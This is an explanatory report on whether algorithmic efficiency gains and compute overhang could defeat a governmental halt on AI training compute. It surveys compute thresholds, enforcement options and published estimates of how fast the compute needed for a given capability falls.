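# Algorithmic efficiency gains and compute overhang as threats to halting AI scaling

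## What would it mean to halt AI scaling, and what could defeat it?

Since about 2010, developers have made artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable largely by training them with more computation, a practice known as scaling. Some researchers fear that scaling will produce a system nobody can control, and they want governments to stop the largest training runs from growing. Their proposal assumes that capability tracks computation closely enough that limiting computation would also limit capability, and that governments could enforce the limit.

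### Training compute and capability

A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and coding agents, is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters by running the model over a great deal of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip for AI data centres that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A language model's training compute is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion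 tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A single A100 would need about 4,400 weeks to do this at its rated speed, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chip performance per dollar doubles only every two to two and a half years, and that the rest of the growth came from developers spending more and linking more chips together.

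AI developers spent money on scaling because the results were predictable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error on its training task (for a language model, predicting the next word) falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. The laws predict particular skills less reliably. Some skills seem to appear suddenly, though researchers dispute how much of this is due to scoring that gives no partial credit.

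In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested how much of the progress in language models is explained by compute. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance among the best models, while better methods mattered much more for smaller models.

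The data in that study stop in March 2025, and developers have since relied more on other techniques. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers, although larger initial training runs still help. This makes it less clear which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial run, since later fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent more compute, whereas a recital of the EU's AI Act counts both. The difference is minor for a reporting rule, but a prohibition that ignored later training would leave developers free to scale it.

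### Why compute is the input to limit

AI development needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons.

Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws as much power as a town. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Published algorithms are harder to control because anyone can easily copy them, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces,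 and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI processors.

None of this makes enforcement easy. A state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. But compute is still easier to count and confiscate than ideas for better algorithms.

### The safeguard, and what "dangerous" means

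Producing a dangerous system takes some minimum amount of training compute, which depends on the methods available at the time. A halt on scaling aims to keep every training run below that minimum.

Authors differ on which AI systems count as dangerous. Barnett (2026) gives one of the more explicit definitions in *The Closing Window*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose researchers have drafted several plans for a halt. He calls a system catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include a model that harms nobody but is good at AI research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,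 focus on a more distant threshold, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but they too want to stop short of systems that could automate AI research.

Barnett argues for acting on training rather than use because use takes far less hardware. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it, so once a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch every small cluster that could run it. A government also can't undo the training afterwards. The parameters of the largest openly available models fill about one terabyte, ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines, and no one has a method for proving to a rival state that every copy is gone.

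Nobody knows where the danger level lies, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and Barnett adds that developers cannot tell what capabilities a system will have before they train it. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the compute used to train some models already in use, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP). This limit is set low to allow for the uncertainty and is not an estimate of where danger begins.

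Barnett's regime would let people keep using existing models because he judges that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If he is wrong, limiting training would not be enough, because a dangerous model would already exist. His judgement seems most likely to be wrong on the criterion about helping to develop other systems, since, as he notes, AI companies are racing to automate their own research.

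### Four kinds of halt

A halt is any rule that stops frontier training compute from growing, and a pause is a halt meant to be temporary. People who argue about halts often have different rules in mind.

A regulator could cap the size of training runs by setting a maximum number of operations for any one model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither for smaller ones. The compute thresholds in current laws work differently. Under the EU's AI Act, as Heim and Koessler describe it, a provider that passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce risks, but the Act does not prohibit the training.

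A regulator could also limit the hardware a developer may use, and so the number of operations per second. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a later Nvidia chip) outside monitored facilities, a cluster worth about $500,000 in 2025. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, also separates a cap on total operations from a cap on hardware capacity. The distinction matters because a developer with few chips can perform more operations by running them for longer. In a cost estimate, Sastry and colleagues put an H100's speed at 990 trillion operations a second and assume that training uses 30 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need between six and seven years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A limit of this size therefore helps enforce the cap on training runs where no inspector is present, though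 less well if developers learn to use more of the chips' capacity.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, propose a global moratorium on producing AI chips. They cite projections that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the hardware for a dangerous system may not exist yet. Only dozens of highly advanced plants make such chips, and rival states could check fairly easily that production had stopped. Sastry and colleagues discuss a milder version, a yearly quota, and warn that it would raise prices and discourage investment in chipmaking. A production stop alone would halt scaling only after a delay, because it would leave existing chips in use. Most AI compute goes to inference, meaning running models that are already trained, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs for a while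 by moving chips from inference to training.

Scher and colleagues would restrict capabilities research as well as compute because, they argue, restricting only hardware or only algorithms lets capability rise through the other. They would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and would have inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Verification would depend more on monitoring people than machines. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, and they would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to learn what those researchers are doing. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Research also lacks much of what made compute attractive to regulators, because ideas can't be counted and are hard to withhold.

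### Effective compute and the two objections

Compute limits act on the number of operations, but capability also depends on how well developers use them. To put both on one scale, researchers speak of effective compute:

E = A × C

C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms or data have reduced the compute needed for a fixed capability since some reference date. If a capability that once took 3 × 10^23 FLOP now takes 10^23, A is 3. Effective compute, E, is A × C. If a halt freezes C while A triples, the next model performs as if its developer had trained it with the old methods on three times the compute. To hold E constant, a regulator would have to cut the permitted C to a third.

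*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combined the two factors to estimate that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments rose by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018.

It is still a simplification. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses the concept but lists what it leaves out. An innovation might save a factor of two in a tiny model and a factor of ten in an enormous one, in which case A depends on C. Progress may also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it produces new ones. Both points matter for a halt, because a halt keeps models small and is meant to prevent a capability that no model has yet reached.

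The first objection to a halt is that efficiency gains weaken the cap. As A rises, runs within a fixed limit produce more and more capable models, until one of them is dangerous. The estimates that Barnett collects in *The Closing Window* put the growth in A at 3 to 60 times a year.

The second objection is overhang, the capability increase that developers could quickly obtain from unused hardware or methods once a restriction was lifted. Chips and methods keep improving during a pause. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on a 2023 debate about pausing AI, sets out a version of the argument in which a single jump at the end of the pause replaces the gradual progress that would have given people time to find and fix faults.

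## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Both objections depend on the growth of A, the efficiency factor in effective compute. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year, which is too wide to settle much. After three years, a developer would need 1/27 of the original compute for the same capability at 3× a year, and less than 1/200,000 at 60×. The estimates differ partly because the data are thin and partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different quantities.

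Measuring A properly would mean training old and new methods side by side at many scales, which is expensive. Most estimates instead use lists of released models, with each model's release date, training compute and capability score. Anson Ho (2026) writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that usable lists are short because developers often don't disclose their compute and most tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Ho works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles much of the public data on AI training, and he led two of the main estimates. He notes that the error bars across the published estimates run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

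### Fitting a line at one capability level

The simpler method starts with a threshold, such as a score of 50 on some test. The researcher finds the first model that reached it, then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher plots these models' compute, on a logarithmic scale, against their release dates. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the yearly fall in compute.

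Suppose the first model to reach the threshold took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, another reached it a year later with 2 × 10^24, and a third reached it a year after that with 3.2 × 10^23. The compute needed fell 25-fold in two years, or an average of 5-fold a year. A model that reached the threshold after eighteen months with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would not count, because an earlier model had already reached it with less.

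*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the 2020 paper behind the 7.5-million figure, applied this method to image classifiers. The compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of roughly 1.7× a year, slower than nearly every later estimate.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ by about a factor of ten depending on the capability threshold chosen. As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, developers using early methods could reach an easy threshold just by adding compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. With a hard threshold, better methods seem to explain nearly all of the progress, because early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it.

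Yearly estimates are even less reliable when the models compared were released close together. If compute falls by a factor r in m months, the yearly rate is r^(12/m), so a small m turns an ordinary difference into an enormous yearly rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 took about 5× less training compute, which would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12 a year, or about 244 million. This figure is wrong because the 5× difference reflects how two companies trained their models, not a month of progress across the field.

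A trend line fitted to many models released over several years is more reliable than this. But few capability thresholds have enough data to fit one, because a test that could distinguish between 2020 models is usually too easy for 2025 models.

### Fitting an equation to all the models

The alternative is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date, using every model whatever its score, so that no one has to choose a threshold. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this amounts to averaging over thresholds. It also points out that the method needs a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to hold exactly.

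The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law in which the prediction error L depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

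L = P/N^α + Q/D^β

P, Q, α and β are constants. They added time to the equation by assuming that better methods make parameters and data more effective at steady rates g and h. After t years, a model with N parameters and D data performs as if it had N × e^(gt) parameters and D × e^(ht) data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose among them by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

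In Ho et al.'s preferred model, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7× reduction per year, which most people round to 3×, and the interval corresponds to 1.8× to 6.3×. Over ten years, that rate compounds to about 20,000-fold, close to the 22,000-fold total that people often quote for 2012 to 2023. With updated data, Ho now gives a wider interval of 1.5× to 64× per year, around the same central figure.

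This number is best treated as a historical estimate, since the data end in 2023. The study also deliberately covers only pre-training, the initial training run on large amounts of text, and leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards.

There is also a statistical difficulty, which affects every estimate of this kind. Developers added compute and improved their methods in the same years, so from a list of models alone it is hard to tell which of the two raised performance. Ho and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this. First they built a single capability scale by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), on the assumption that one number can stand for a model's ability. GPT-4, from March 2023, sits at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year. They then related capability to compute:

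capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To keep better methods from affecting the estimate, k was estimated within families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, and their average k was 0.168. With k fixed, b could be calculated for every other model from its capability and compute. Among models that advanced the frontier, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

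Because k appears in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated rate. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20×. Including confidence intervals, estimates from the three families range from 1× to 50× a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate for the whole industry therefore depends on a slope measured on twelve models from one company.

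They also estimated the rate in several other ways from the same data. Estimating k from all models together, instead of within families, gives 2.7× a year (95 per cent interval 1.1× to 6.5×). This is probably too low, since later models had better methods as well as more compute, and the fit attributes the whole improvement to compute. A regression that includes both compute and release date gives 20× (7× to 40×), but the two rise together, so the fit can't separate their effects well. Following the models with the highest b, rather than those with the highest capability, gives 9× (3× to 40×). Keeping distilled models in gives 5×. Fitting lines at ten capability levels, as in the threshold method, gives a median of 10×, with a spread from 2× to 400×.

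These results agree that efficiency improves severalfold a year but agree on little else. Their authors call the estimates highly uncertain.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached. Anyone with dates, scores and compute figures can measure it. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

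Frontier progress is much harder to observe. To measure it since 2012, researchers would need to know how well the methods of 2012 would have performed with today's compute, but nobody trained those models. They therefore train or collect small models and extrapolate.

Catching up should be easier than going first, because a follower knows that the goal is attainable, may learn how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Training on those outputs, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to match what the leader's model can already do, but Ho notes that it doesn't by itself make higher capabilities achievable with the same compute. On the other hand, Scher mentions that if extra compute helps less and less at the frontier, better methods could matter a great deal there. It is unclear how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

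Scher measured catch-up with the threshold method. He used compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten common benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He fitted a line at each of a dozen score levels. At level 20, the compute needed fell 8.6× a year, based on eight record-holders over more than two years. At level 45, it fell about 30,000× a year, based on six models released within seven months. At level 50, it fell 2.1× a year, based on only two models.

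The overall estimate depends on how one combines these slopes. Their median is 16× a year. A weighted average gives 57×, which Scher rounds to 60× for his title. He chose the weights himself, partly to favour levels with many record-holders. His overall judgement, which also draws on other studies, is 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

The median is more trustworthy than the headline figure, which is a weighted average. A commenter on the post objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were inefficient models whose developers had compensated with more compute, so any trend line starting from them was bound to fall steeply. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted average dropped to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim that the two models drove the results, but added that a measure that changes so much when two data points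 are removed is not very reliable.

Errors in the compute figures also bias the result in one direction. The method selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so it tends to favor models whose compute was underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, until he corrected several such figures. The starting points can also be wrong. GPT-4 appears in his data as the first model to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed the lowest of these earlier. Those models were missing from the data because they lacked a score or a compute figure.

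Even so, the critic agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. Both then forecast how much compute a developer would need within a year to match the score (rounded to 65) of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and the critic expected 3 × 10^23, a fall of about 13-fold. Their forecast intervals overlapped heavily, so they disagreed more about the quality of the method than about the size of the number.

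Mertens and colleagues, cited above, also estimated the progress that all developers shared. It multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between a period centred on early 2023 and one centred on late 2024, or about 3.5× a year. They separately tracked the smallest model that could reach a modest fixed score. Among major developers, its compute fell 50-fold in little more than two years, or at least 6× a year. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or some 60× a year. The compute needed for an existing capability therefore fell much faster than the shared progress in methods, because some developers and some individual models were far more efficient than the average.

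The studies by Ho and his co-authors are harder to classify as measuring either catch-up or frontier progress. The 2024 estimate averages over strong and weak models, and it covers only pre-training, so it misses much of what makes catching up easy. The main 2025 estimate comes closer to frontier progress because it follows the models that set capability records and leaves out distilled ones. It implies that if a halt froze training compute, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with the 0.55 that the frontier has been gaining. This projection assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) call that into question.

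### If better developers use less compute

The 2024 equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. It implies, for example, that a university group in 2023 trained its models as efficiently as OpenAI did. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can make the estimated rate of progress much too high or much too low.

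Developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company with excellent methods might need only a modest training run to produce a leading model, while a rival with worse methods makes up the difference with a huge one. A researcher who assumes their methods are equally good will see similar results from both runs and conclude that scale matters less than it does. He will then attribute too much of the large improvement in models over the years to the passage of time, and his estimate of the efficiency gain will be too high.

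The estimate can instead come out too low if the companies with the best methods also run the largest training runs, because the researcher then attributes to scale some of the gains that came from better methods.

Whitfill works this out for a simplified case in which only the amount of data varies:

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × t

As before, L is the error, D the amount of data and t the year. β measures how much the error falls with more data, and β_year how much it falls with time alone. The rate of efficiency progress is β_year/β, which is how fast D could shrink each year without changing L. He proves that, under mild assumptions, the estimated rate is too high when better methods tend to be used with smaller datasets and too low when they tend to be used with larger ones.

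He has one comparison that suggests how large the error is. Experiments that hold the methods fixed, and so can't have this bias, give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study's estimate was about 0.04. Because the rate is calculated by dividing by β, a β that is nine times too small would inflate the rate ninefold.

That factor of nine applies to the continuous growth rate, not to the yearly multiple. A halving time of 8.4 months means a growth rate of 0.99 a year, and a ninth of that is 0.11. The compute needed would then fall by a factor of only about 1.12 a year and take more than six years to halve.

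Whitfill doesn't claim to have established this drastic revision. He calls it a first-pass argument and says the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also simulated the problem using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and an assumed true rate of 45 per cent a year. When better methods were moderately correlated with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), the regression estimated 16.5 per cent. With an equally strong correlation between better methods and smaller datasets, it estimated 93 per cent. He warns readers not to take the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he let developers differ.

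Developers differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, which gives each major developer its own level of efficiency, the best was about 60 times as efficient as the average small developer. Even after allowing for company and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. Developers of larger models also seemed to get less out of each unit of compute, a pattern that would make the older estimates too high. But the relationship was not statistically significant, so the direction of the bias remains uncertain.

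After allowing for differences between developers, the regression still gives a shared gain of about 3.5× a year. This result is not conclusive, because developers still choose compute model by model and a company's efficiency also changes over time. Measuring k within model families, as the 2025 study did, is another partial remedy, but it leaves very few models to measure with. Whitfill prefers experiments in which the researcher, not the company, sets the compute and the algorithm.

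### Post-training and test scores

The estimates leave out post-training, the further training that follows the initial run. Ho regards this as an especially serious gap. Post-training includes the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. There isn't enough public data on post-training compute to fit a trend.

This can bias an estimate either way. A study of pre-training alone leaves out real gains. By one estimate that Ho lists, early reasoning models brought a one-off efficiency gain of about 10× on science and mathematics tests. A study that uses the finished model's scores includes these gains, but if its compute figures cover only the initial run, it omits the compute used in post-training. Scher believes that post-training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models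 he studied, in which case the omission would matter little. He names Grok 4 as an exception, and such exceptions may have become more common.

Reasoning models raise a further problem, since they need more compute each time someone uses them. Scher found an example when he checked his own result by comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, surpassed it with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an 11-fold fall equivalent to 47× a year. But the newer model needed more compute at inference, which offset part of the saving in training. It wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests, and running them cost about $38 instead of $3.40 at Scher's preferred prices.

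Running costs clearly matter for the profitability of a commercial service. Scher thinks they matter much less for catastrophic risk, since a malicious user can afford a few dollars per task, and he cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replied that current models are still far from being dangerous at trivial cost, so running costs do matter for the tasks that can be measured now.

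Efficiency gains may also look faster than they are because benchmark scores can overstate ability. If developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, newer and smaller models will pass a threshold without the general ability it once indicated. Test questions also leak into training data over time, which would also inflate scores.

Ho and colleagues (2025) tested for such tuning. They split recent benchmarks by whether any leading developer had publicly reported a score on them, and estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier, and a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. So tuning doesn't seem to account for much of the trend, at least in 2024 and 2025. The test would miss any tuning that helps equally on both groups,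 and it can't show how scores on either group relate to real work. Ho's later view is that the problem should make people slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress.

The shared gain also depends on the subject tested. It rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems instead of general knowledge and reasoning. If a dangerous capability lies in an area where developers concentrate their effort, a general index could understate how quickly the compute needed for it falls.

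### A range to carry forward

| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Equation with compute and date | 2.7× (often given as 3×) | 1.8–6.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with updated data | An average over strong and weak models |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 179 models on 38 benchmarks; k from 12 models | Equation, with k measured within families | 6× | 1–50× across families | Frontier progress |
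| Ho and colleagues (2025), date regression | Same scores | Equation with compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) | An average over strong and weak models |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), fitted lines | Same scores, ten capability levels | Threshold | 10× (median) | 2–400× across levels | Catch-up |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Regression with developer effects | About 3.5× (7.5× over the period) | – | Progress shared by all developers |
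| Scher, fitted lines | Up to 80 models per score level, 2023–2025 | Threshold | 16× (median); 57× (weighted average) | 2–30,000× across levels | Catch-up |
| Scher, overall view | The same, with other studies | Judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | Catch-up |
| Ho (2026) | The published estimates | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | Not separated |

Ho says his guess could change from day to day, and he sees a problem with it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, the newer methods would be about a million times as efficient, which is hard to believe given that the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data may explain part of the gap, and the rate may have risen recently.

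Comparisons over long periods tend to give lower estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay attributes about 6× of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold saving works out to a little under 2× a year. However, GPT-2's level is an easy threshold, which makes better methods look less important.

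Falling prices are poor evidence for the highest estimates of efficiency gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites price falls of 9× to 900× a year for a fixed capability, but these also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. With hardware taken out, the algorithmic part is close to the pre-training rate of about 3× a year. Quoted figures of "10× a year" may also include more than efficiency. The 10× in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is the growth of effective compute, which includes roughly fourfold yearly growth in physical compute and so leaves only about 2.5× for efficiency.

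The compute needed to match a capability that some model already has falls by a factor of 10 to 20 a year as a reasonable central estimate, with a reasonable range of 3 to 60. The evidence on progress at the frontier is weaker and points to a lower rate, perhaps 3× to 6× a year. Given Whitfill's argument, the frontier rate could be not far above 1×, and given the evidence from the LLaMA 3.1 family, it could also be above 10×. The 60× figure describes how quickly followers may reproduce a leader's results, and nobody has shown that leaders themselves advance nearly that fast.

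## Which efficiency gains are available to models kept small?

All of these rates come from years when developers were also training ever larger models. A halt would end that growth, and efficiency might not keep improving at the same pace without it. Some methods save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one, so a developer who can't scale up gets only part of their benefit.

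### Lifting the line or steepening it

In 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted the equation capability = k × log(training compute) + b, which is a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A better method can raise b, which lifts the whole line, or raise k, which makes the line steeper.

Suppose an old method scores 40 on some test at 10^22 FLOP and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Method L adds 5 points at every scale. To get those 5 points with the old method, a developer would need 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute, however large the run. This factor is called the compute-equivalent gain. Method S is no better than the old method at 10^20 FLOP, but it gains 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute.

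| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method: score | Method L: score | Method L: compute-equivalent gain | Method S: score | Method S: compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 20 | 25 | 3.2× | 20 | 1× |
| 10^22 | 40 | 45 | 3.2× | 44 | 2.5× |
| 10^24 | 60 | 65 | 3.2× | 68 | 6.3× |
| 10^26 | 80 | 85 | 3.2× | 92 | 16× |

Method S gives a scale-dependent efficiency gain, which grows with the compute used in training. If a regulator caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, method S still gives developers a 6.3× gain, about twice as much as method L. The gain stays at 6.3× for as long as the cap holds, whereas a developer free to train with 10^26 FLOP would get 16× from the same method.

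An analyst who compared each year's largest models against the old method would record the rise from 6.3× to 16× as algorithmic progress, though all of it came from extra compute. In their main estimate, Ho and colleagues let better methods change only b, and they left the size of any change in k for future work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case. In the notation used here, they replace E = A × C with

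E = min(A, C) × C

Under this formula, better algorithms raise effective compute, E, only while A is smaller than C. Beyond that point, E stays at C² until the developer trains with more compute, whatever new algorithms are discovered. If algorithms worked like this, a cap on compute would eventually cap capability too. The formula is only an illustration, but past progress seems to have tended toward this pattern.

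### Where the gains of 2012 to 2023 came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain often quoted for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model to see how much worse it learns. Their test model was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error.

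No component saved as much as 2×. The largest saving, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) saved 1.67×, and a newer way of representing word order saved 1.44×. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching to Transformers, gives 21.7×, but in a direct comparison a complete modern Transformer was only 7.9× as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017.

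They then added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better data (3×), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), and mixture-of-experts models (2×), which use only a few parts of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

Since the ablations used very little compute, the missing gains might appear only in larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a line to each. With C as training compute, the part of the error that more training can remove fell as follows:

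LSTM: error ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: error ∝ C^(−0.093)

To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its advantage grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9× as efficient at a fairly high level of error and 29× as efficient at a lower one. By contrast, an early Transformer and a modern one had almost the same slope, so the refinements made since 2017 helped about equally at every scale tested.

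The other change found to depend on scale corrected a mistake. A rule published in 2020 was to spend extra compute mostly on making models larger. In 2022, researchers showed with a model named Chinchilla that the number of parameters and the amount of training data should grow in equal proportion. The efficiency lost by following the old rule increases with scale, though nobody knows how many developers followed it.

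Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers improves efficiency by 352×, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7×, and improvements that help equally at all scales by 2.6×, for a combined gain of about 3,360×. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which they use because gains multiply. They estimate that the whole decade's progress at 10^16 FLOP might have been only 20×, or about 1.3× a year.

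The weakness of this result is its long extrapolation. The largest runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual approximation, roughly 65,000 times less than the scale at which the 3,360× gain is estimated. If the true difference between the two slopes is 25 per cent larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the lines anchored to the data at 10^16 FLOP. The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have not made a similar effort with large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

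*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from an intermediate scale, using the translation results published with the first Transformer. One Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, while the best earlier system of comparable quality took 7.7 × 10^19. From this and a similar comparison, the paper estimates the Transformer's advantage at 20× to 50×. Gundlach and colleagues' line gives a moderately higher figure of about 77× for models of 2017. It seems safe to conclude that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but its size at today's scale is much less certain.

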